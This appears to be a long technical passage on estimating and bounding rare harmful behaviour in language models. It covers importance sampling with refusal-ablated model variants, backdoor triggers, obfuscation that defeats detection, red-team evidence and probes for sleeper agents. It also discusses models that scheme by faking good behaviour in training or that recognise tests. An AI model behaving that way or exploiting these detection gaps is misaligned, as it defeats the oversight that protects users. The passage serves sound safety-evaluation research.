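Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models by making unsafe versions of the model under test. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusal, and partly remove it while the model generates text. The altered model complies more often but otherwise writes much like the original, which keeps the importance weights manageable.

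Two further techniques can bring the proposal closer to the original model. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at each token, which guarantees that the proposal can produce anything the original can. The second lets the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. An automated search then chooses the settings that should give the least noisy estimates. Even with mixing, long responses can have enormous importance weights, because small mismatches at each token multiply over hundreds of tokens.

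For 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Other experiments covered how often two models flattered users or invented facts when asked harmless but leading questions. Across the experiments, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, with the largest savings for the rarest behaviors. It took only 500 samples to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

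Testing one response per query can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 plain samples was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge labeled the responses, and even rare false alarms could inflate the 10,000-sample figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless.

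Plain sampling also can't check estimates far below one in 10,000, because 10,000 samples usually contain no failures at such rates. Some of the estimates are much smaller. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. One of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000, which plain sampling can confirm.

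Rewordings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model handles the request in general. A tester can instead measure many queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries from the same distribution exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of queries exceed a threshold τ, a sample of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues measured 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% quite accurately. The random split made this easier because it put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both parts. If no measured query exceeds τ, the measured F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero, so a tester still needs something like Jones and colleagues' line to estimate the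 risk beyond the sample.

This kind of measurement can provide better data for that line than the probability of one fixed sentence. However, it requires the model's parameters, so it is available to developers but not to outsiders who only have access to a chatbot.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

Elicitation probabilities describe the randomness of responses to a given query. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied randomness in the input instead, using models that always chose the most likely next token. They asked how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true rates by running small models, with one to four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have given an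 estimate of zero.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. They used gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the token's score. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, worked with the model's activations just before the output instead of searching for a triggering input. It split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned tens of thousands of real activations into billions of artificial ones, and the method counted how many would produce the token. Importance sampling did best, and quadratic logit decomposition came second.

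In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* revisited this ranking. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. The 2026 paper used a measure that can score the raw estimates, including zeros, and found that the search methods frequently returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

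The 2026 paper's own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten passes each of seven stages, the estimate is one in ten million. This method was generally less biased. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition scored best because it tends to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

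These results are preliminary. At a rate of one in a billion, the "true" value comes from only about four occurrences, so its standard error is nearly half its size. The new method can also find activations that no actual text would produce. Every test concerned a single token, used inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and was run on models with at most four layers. The 2026 paper describes its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

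### Bounds that are certain

An estimate can be too high or too low, and the methods so far give no firm limit on the error. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities. When the text along a branch becomes harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it.

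Suppose the algorithm finds one harmful branch with probability 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 and a separate one with probability 0.000005. The model then produces harm with a probability of at least 0.000025, because unexplored branches can only add to that total. The algorithm uses the model's activations to guess which branches are likely to turn harmful. If it guesses badly, the total is smaller but still a valid lower bound.

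The guarantee applies to one prompt, one model, fixed sampling settings and a maximum response length. It depends on a checker that decides what counts as harmful, and it assumes that a harmful response stays harmful however it continues. Under those conditions the lower bound holds with certainty, but the upper bound holds only at a stated confidence because it comes from ordinary sampling and the Clopper–Pearson interval. If no sampled response is harmful, the upper bound is about as loose as the rule of three would suggest.

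In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about 4 in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced only about 70 responses, none of them harmful, which gave an upper bound of 5.2% at 95% confidence. The upper bound is about 120,000 times the lower bound. The checker looked for the names of three chemicals, so it would also have counted a response as harmful if it mentioned one only as a warning.

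A positive lower bound can prove that a model is not perfectly safe on a prompt, and it comes with examples that developers can use in training. A lower bound of zero leaves open whether the model is safe on that prompt. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work, but a bound for a single prompt already implies one for the overall failure rate. If a prompt makes up one in 1,000 real queries, the overall failure rate is at least a thousandth of that prompt's lower bound.

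### A sharp trigger

The models in the experiments above had no planted trigger, but we can work out from the methods' formulas how they would handle one. On queries without its trigger phrase, model B has an elicitation probability of exactly 0, so there are no scores to fit a line to.

Now give B a tiny chance of the same failure on ordinary queries, so that a line can be fitted. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10^12 and the tenth highest is 1 in 10^15. Extending the line to ten million queries gives a highest probability of about 1 in 80,000 and about a 0.01% chance of at least one failure. The actual chance is 63%, the probability that the phrase appears at least once in those queries.

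The ten highest scores all come from queries without the phrase, so they can't be used to predict the failure it triggers. Extreme-value theory describes the tail only when n is large enough, and for B that means large enough for the queries to include the phrase. Adding test queries makes the fitted line more precise but no more accurate until one of them contains the phrase, and by then the failure is obvious without a forecast.

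Importance sampling fails differently. When Angell and colleagues apply it to responses, it correctly gives a value near zero for any query without the phrase. An unsafe version of B may give many harmful responses to such a query, but B itself would almost never give them, so their weights are tiny. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that B is safe on other queries.

When applied to inputs, the method can wrongly estimate even the quantity it is meant to measure. Suppose the proposal distribution favors hostile-sounding requests, but the trigger is an innocuous phrase that it produces once in a trillion draws. The chance that 65,536 draws include the phrase is about one in 15 million, and if none do, the estimate is zero. The same number of draws from the ordinary input distribution would have a 0.65% chance of including it. Using an informed guess about where failures occur is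 therefore worse than sampling inputs normally if the guess points away from the trigger.

A search can find a trigger much more easily if partial matches also make the failure more likely. Wu and Hilton's models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If each correct token of a four-token trigger made the failure slightly more likely, a search could find the trigger one position at a time in at most about 193,000 tries, compared with about five quintillion possible combinations if only the complete trigger had any effect. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often set off the behavior, which is encouraging because near misses would then have higher elicitation probabilities and could appear among the top ten.

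Wu and Hilton acknowledge that importance sampling is likely to fail when triggering inputs are hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random, so an estimate doesn't always require an example of the failure. This method relies on knowing the structure of the hash function, but a tester who records B's activations on ordinary text may have nothing that reflects the phrase.

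They also suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. In principle, the test would then cover triggers such as a future date. But the estimation method would have to detect an extremely small probability of failure from inputs it may never find, and these methods handle that case worst.

The table shows which rare failures the two main approaches can reach.

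| Failure | Extrapolating the highest elicitation probabilities | Weighted sampling of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Slight chance on every query (model C) | Yes, since every query has the same elicitation probability | Yes, if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful response |
| Chance that varies gradually between queries | Usually, if test and deployment queries share a distribution | Yes, for each query tested |
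| Certain failure on a phrase missing from the test (model B) | No | No, unless the tester supplies the phrase |
| Failure on a kind of query that becomes common after release | Only if the test already includes that kind in realistic numbers | Yes, for examples the tester includes |

The unplanted triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found fall between the second and third rows. One of their models almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions but often did when it had to answer as a Python string. A forecast based on the standard questions would have estimated the tail only for prompts without that cue. If a test set drawn from real traffic had included a few such requests, their scores would probably have been among the ten highest.

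## What can assumptions about the model, or a look inside it, add to the record?

For any finite set of test results, there is a policy that matches every result and misbehaves on all other inputs. More tests rule out some of these policies but never all of them, because there is always one that misbehaves only on untested inputs. This objection to relying on tests is logically correct, but the same reasoning applies to a model that fails every test. That model might behave perfectly on all other prompts, but nobody would release it because of that possibility.

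A record changes the odds between two hypotheses by its likelihood ratio. The invented policy is designed to produce the same record as a well-behaved one, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. They depend entirely on how often this kind of training, on this kind of data, produces such a model. Inventing a thousand more policies doesn't make a hidden failure more likely, because the total probability that training produces one is divided among them.

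*Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a version of this question for models that fake good behavior in training to gain power later. One reason to expect such models is that many possible goals would give a model a reason to fake good behavior, while few goals are the intended ones, so training might easily produce one of the many. *Scheming AIs* notes that this counting argument can fail because it ignores selection. If training actively works against such models, that pressure may quickly outweigh even a large difference in the number of goals.

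Selection does little against model B because its failure barely affects the average training loss. But a rare trigger needs a cause, and the triggers that researchers have found came from planted examples or from patterns in the training data. A developer can look for both.

### Half the prior on "never fails"

Suppose a tester gives a probability of 50% to the hypothesis that a model never fails. The other 50% goes to the hypothesis that it sometimes fails, and the tester has to decide how often. If the tester spreads this half evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, as in the uniform prior used earlier, the chance of n clean tests under the alternative is 1/(n + 1). After 1,000 clean tests,

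P(never fails | record) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,001) ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose the alternative is a model that fails once in ten million tests, as B does. It passes 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.9999, so

P(never fails | record) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9999) ≈ 50.0025%

Both calculations use the same record and the same initial 50%. But 99% of the evenly spread alternative consists of models that fail on more than one input in 100, and 1,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed those. Only one part in ten million consists of models that fail at least as rarely as B, so a tester who chooses the even spread has practically ruled out B before running any tests.

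Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that the even spread is less cautious than it looks. It looks pessimistic because it puts a faulty system's expected failure rate at one half, but with a rate that high, a few clean tests are enough to dismiss the possibility of a fault. Assuming that a faulty system always fails would look even more pessimistic, yet a single clean test would then rule out a fault.

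They look instead for the alternative that makes the prediction worst. Let P₀ be the prior probability that the system never fails, and suppose that otherwise it fails at some rate q. The chance that N more uses go well after n clean tests is

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n+N)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n]

The chance that the next uses go well is 1 if q is 0, since nothing can then go wrong, and also if q is 1, since the tests have then ruled out the alternative. It is lower in between. With P₀ at 50% and 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 uses go well is lowest when q is about one in 1,135. It is then 83%, compared with 99.95% for the even spread. A system with that failure rate has a 41% chance of passing the tests and is still likely to fail in the next 1,000 uses.

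The table applies the formula to other cases, with the worst q for each.

| Prior probability of "never fails" | Next n/10 uses | Next n uses | Next 10n uses | Any number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

The last column equals the prior. After 100,000 clean tests, the uniform prior alone gave only a one in 10,000 chance that a billion uses would all go well. Starting with a 50% belief that the model never fails raises this chance to at least 50%, but almost none of the improvement comes from the tests.

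A prior and a test record can still complement each other. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, an expert is 90% sure that some aircraft software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. Regulators would be unlikely to accept the remaining 10% chance if it meant a failure on one flight in 100. But about 300 clean flights under realistic conditions would be strong evidence against such a high rate. Tests can rule out the common failures, and the prior covers failures too rare for any feasible test. The hardest failures to exclude are those too rare for the tests to catch but too common to ignore in use.

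### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the parts they can defend. The result is the worst conclusion that follows from any prior consistent with those parts.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with an expert who makes a single statement, such as being 99% sure that a system's failure rate is at most one in 2,000. The worst prior that fits puts the whole 99% at exactly one in 2,000 and the other 1% on certain failure. The probability that the next use fails is then

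0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

or about one in 95. The 1% of doubt accounts for nearly all of it. After 50 clean tests certain failure is impossible, and the worst case falls to 0.000573, close to the expert's original figure.

More testing can't bring the claimed failure rate below one in 2,000, because the expert never expressed a belief about lower rates. To support a lower figure, the expert must give some probability to lower rates or to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple, formally checked system may have no faults than saying that a system too complex to be fault-free fails extremely rarely. A language model with billions of parameters is much more like the complex system.

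Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapt the method to driverless cars, which also depend on machine learning. They suppose that before road testing the developer has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering target, a failure rate of at most g per mile. The developer wants to show that the rate is below some less demanding limit p. After n miles without a failure, the worst prior has a weight of θ at exactly g and the rest just above p, so the developer's confidence is at least

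θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Kalra and Paddock used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If p is that rate and g is a hundredth of it, a developer who starts out 90% confident in the target needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. A developer who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as the 275 million from the rule of three, and one who starts at 10% needs about 477 million. So a prior can reduce testing considerably, but only if the developer has strong evidence before testing starts.

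Such evidence can come from simulations, or from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means even if the rest of the car relies on machine learning. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a monitor that brings the car safely to a stop. The online shop could similarly have ordinary code reject every refund above $10. It would then need to check only a few lines of code to be confident that no larger refund goes out, whatever the language model does on rare inputs.

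The prior should also be based on what share of similar systems, developed and checked in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. If 30 models from the same training process had no hidden triggers, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 10% on the share of such models with triggers. But nobody can be certain that the 30 had none. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge this circularity. They avoid it by replacing "never fails" with a failure rate close to zero, which a long period of operation without failures can support. Developers replace language models within months, so few accumulate such a history.

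With this method, a prior that is the worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another, so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for predictions about a given number of future uses, including after tests with some failures. Salako and Muhammad also caution that even small departures from independence between tests can change the conclusions significantly. Salako and Zhao (2022) developed a separate version for test results that may be correlated, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

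A developer can also expand a model's use gradually as evidence from earlier use accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of a release is only as long as the conservative prediction supports. In the table above, someone with a 50% prior can be 97% sure that the next n/10 uses will go well. If they do, n is 10% larger for the next stage. Getting from 100,000 clean uses to a billion this way takes about 97 stages. The model is no safer than it would be in a single large release, but the developer can stop after the first failure, which helps only if that failure is tolerable.

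### Limiting what the model could be

The trigger of an invented policy can be anywhere because nothing restricts what kind of function the model computes. Learning theory measures the freedom of a class of yes-or-no functions by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers.

Alarms that sound whenever the temperature is above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. For any one temperature, some cut-offs set off the alarm and others don't, but for two temperatures, no cut-off makes it sound at the lower and stay silent at the higher. Alarms that sound only between two cut-offs have a VC dimension of 2. The class of all yes-or-no functions on k-bit inputs has a VC dimension of 2^k, because it contains every pattern of answers on all 2^k inputs.

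Christiano and colleagues use this measure to analyze the game described at the start, in which a defender sees a function and one input and must say whether the input is a trigger. The attacker may change the function's output on at most a share ε of inputs, and both the original and altered functions must belong to an agreed class. The class is ε-defendable with a given confidence if a single detection strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

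They prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence is 1 minus a constant times dε, or ½ if that is larger, since the defender can always guess. The defender's success therefore approaches certainty only when ε is small compared with 1/d. The winning strategy has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of ordinary inputs and record the function's answers to them.
2. From this sample alone, predict the answer to the suspicious input.
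3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote of the predictions.
4. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, report the input as a trigger.

The predictions go wrong if a sample includes inputs on which the attacker changed the answer. With samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance of this is at most one in five per sample, and the vote makes up for the bad samples. Larger samples make the predictions more accurate, since a known learning method errs with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples. Together, these bounds imply that the defender loses with probability at most about 15dε, given enough votes.

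The table compares this guarantee for a class of VC dimension 1,000 with an ordinary tester's chance of encountering the altered inputs.

| ε | Tester's chance of at least one encounter in 100,000 tests | Defender's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | at least 85% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | at least 98.5% |
| 1 in ten million | 1% | at least 99.85% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | at least 99.985% |

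Rarity hinders the tester, who has to find the trigger, but helps the defender, who already has an input to judge and only needs to work out what the normal answer would be. The rarer the altered inputs are, the more ordinary answers the defender can collect without including any of them.

The theorem also explains why the original objection is strong. If the class contains every function on k-bit inputs and all inputs are equally likely, even changing a single answer gives an ε of 1/2^k, which is exactly 1/d, so the defender has no useful guarantee. To learn what is normal, the defender needs some limit on what the function could be.

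A VC dimension of 1,000 is tiny for a modern AI model. For typical classes of neural networks, the dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With ten billion parameters, an ε of one in ten million would be far too large for the guarantee to apply. A trained network may well behave more simply than the worst function its architecture allows, but that is a further assumption, part of which a developer can test by training a copy on the model's ordinary answers and measuring how well the copy predicts new ones. The clean copies that Haselhorst, Flek and Mai use to detect triggers depend on similar regularity.

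### Random triggers and hidden code

In this game, the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker picks the original function. Without this rule, the defender can lose even when the VC dimension is 1. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could pick an original function that outputs 1 on it, then alter the function by moving the 1 to another input at random. The defender would see a function with its 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated input. An unaltered function and an ordinary input would look the same, so no strategy could do better than chance.

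If a model misbehaves for its own reasons, its trigger need not be a random draw from the training inputs. It might be a date or a sign that nobody is watching. Christiano and colleagues consider this the main flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models. They also find learning-based defenses unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are somewhat more optimistic about a variant that averages over functions close to the given one, which works at nearly the same values of ε.

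Computation is another obstacle, because the general learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time. Some classes have a faster method, which makes the defense practical for them. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance against the class of all reasonably small circuits. The attacker in the proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behavior. Even a defender with the complete code can't efficiently recognize the part that checks for the trigger.

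Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, though a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the proof lacks. That defender could easily detect the trigger if given the secret key that the attacker started from. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying games in which the defender knows how the function came about.

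Looking at how a function computes its answer can take much less computation than learning to predict it. A decision tree, for example, runs an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. An answer that comes after 30 questions applies to only about one random input in a billion. If the tree has 1,000 possible answers, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 questions or more. An attacker who changes the answer on very few inputs usually has to add a very long series of questions, so the defender can count the questions and report any input that goes through unusually many. This takes a single run of the tree and no other examples.

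Such shortcuts can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from a simple one on exactly one input, although each part of it receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looks for parts receiving unusual combinations would therefore miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a more transparent form makes the trigger obvious, but nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for a large neural network. We can fairly test a monitor against random triggers by planting them in a model and measuring how many it catches.

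### Tests that tell good models from bad ones

A tester who has no access to a model's internals may still be able to replace a fixed list of prompts with a procedure that is better at exposing bad models. Kaur describes any such procedure by two numbers. One is q₁, the probability that the procedure brings out harmful behavior if the model is unacceptable. The other, q₀, is the same probability if the model is acceptable. If n independent runs find nothing, the likelihood ratio of a clean record becomes

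Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur calls the contribution of a single run its discrimination:

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

We measure evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unacceptable. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Three unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds to less than a hundredth of their original value. If the unacceptable model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one half as often, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match one unsuccessful campaign.

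A high success rate against unacceptable models isn't enough to make an unsuccessful campaign strong evidence. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one campaign of the previous kind. If both rates are 90%, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence at all. Red-teaming reports often give an attack success rate, which by itself doesn't let readers distinguish these cases.

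The numbers in these examples are illustrative. To measure q₁, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the bad behavior. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

The number of control runs also matters. If red-teamers find the planted behavior in nine of ten runs, q₁ could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. With q₀ at 10%, an unsuccessful campaign against the real model would then cut the odds by a factor of only 2.3, compared with nine if q₁ were 90%.

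Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If a tester can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

A similar idea appeared earlier in software engineering. *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines a program's testability as the probability that it fails a test if it contains a fault. If every faulty program failed at least one test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests would raise a 50% belief that a program is faultless to about 95%. This works because the assumption rules out faulty programs that fail only once in ten million tests. But Strigini and Povyakalo later pointed out that one usually can't demonstrate such a minimum failure rate, because it is hard to show by experiment that an unlikely event is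 impossible when it has never been observed.

A positive control has the same limitation. Red-teamers who reliably expose a model that gives weapons advice to persistent users may be unable to expose one that gives it only in response to an exact phrase. The control must therefore fail in the same way as the model the tester is worried about. Kaur warns that the measured q₁ will be too high if the real model recognizes tests but the control doesn't.

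### When adapting the questions doesn't help

Srivastava proves a limit for testers who can use any input and base each query on all previous answers. The proof uses the random trigger set described earlier, in which every input has the same small probability ε of being a trigger. Outside that set, the unsafe and safe models give identical answers. The answer to a query that isn't a trigger therefore doesn't help the tester locate the triggers, and the next query has the same probability ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. With m queries, the chance of finding a trigger is at most mε.

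For 100,000 queries and an ε of one in ten million, that is 1%, no better than random sampling. A red-team campaign of 100 prompts against such a model would have a q₁ of at most one in 100,000, so an unsuccessful campaign would provide almost no evidence.

Srivastava also shows that for some model in this family, any estimate of the expected loss in deployment is off on average by at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

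where L is again the difference in expected loss between triggers and other inputs. With L = 1, this comes to about 2.5 in 100 million. The bound is so small because a random trigger set is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. The true difference between the safe and unsafe models is only ten in 100 million, so the guaranteed error is about a quarter of what the tester is trying to measure.

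Real triggers often leave hints, such as the partial triggers that Microsoft found. Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive testers can beat random sampling on less contrived models. A tester who relies on hints assumes that inputs close to the trigger are more likely than others to elicit the failure. Testers can check that assumption on models with planted triggers by measuring how much each fragment of the trigger raises the probability of eliciting the failure.

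### Reading the model's internal state

Srivastava's alternative is a probe, a classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a hidden behavior is active on a given input. Its sensitivity α₁ is the share of triggers it flags, and its specificity α₀ is the share of other inputs it doesn't flag. Srivastava measures the probe's quality by γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

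Even an imperfect probe can show how common triggers are in deployment. If it flags a share f of inputs drawn from real use, then

estimated δ = [f − (1 − α₀)]/γ

The subtraction removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by γ allows for the probe's errors. Suppose a probe with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 4.56% of real prompts. Then about 4% of real prompts are triggers, since (0.0456 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.04. The probe can detect triggers even if the model hasn't yet done anything visibly wrong.

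To estimate the expected loss in deployment to within a, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, Srivastava's theorem asks for at least

(18/γ²a²) · ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and as many from the evaluation distribution. For this probe, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 1.25 million of each. But the proof contains a mistake. Its correction for the losses on flagged and unflagged inputs leaves out how many inputs are in each group. In the example, if every trigger costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the true average loss is 4%, but the formula would settle on −4.6% however much data the tester collected.

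The estimate of how common triggers are doesn't depend on that step. About 23,000 deployment inputs are enough to get it within one percentage point at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average falls far from its expected value.

A developer who can reliably grade the model's outputs on deployment inputs doesn't need a probe for this, because averaging the losses on about 18,400 of those inputs gives the same precision. A probe is more useful when people can't recognize the harm in an output, or when the harm appears only much later.

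Both methods need inputs from deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release. The developer can use recent conversations with an older model instead. If their total variation distance from the new model's real inputs is at most τ, this substitution adds an error of at most τL to the estimated loss.

The estimate also requires knowing the probe's accuracy, and extremely precisely if the trigger is rare. If the true specificity is 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate of δ is off by about 0.11 percentage points, more than 10,000 times the frequency of B's phrase. A probe can be useful for something that rare only if it almost never raises a false alarm. The developer can test this, since running a probe on ordinary prompts requires no human grading. Thirty million prompts without an alarm would put an upper bound of about one in ten million on the false alarm rate. People could then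 examine each alarm in real use.

Measuring a probe's sensitivity is harder because it requires inputs known to be triggers. Researchers can plant triggers for this purpose, as they plant failures to test graders, but a probe that catches planted triggers may still miss one that arose during ordinary training. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own probe for sleeper agents.
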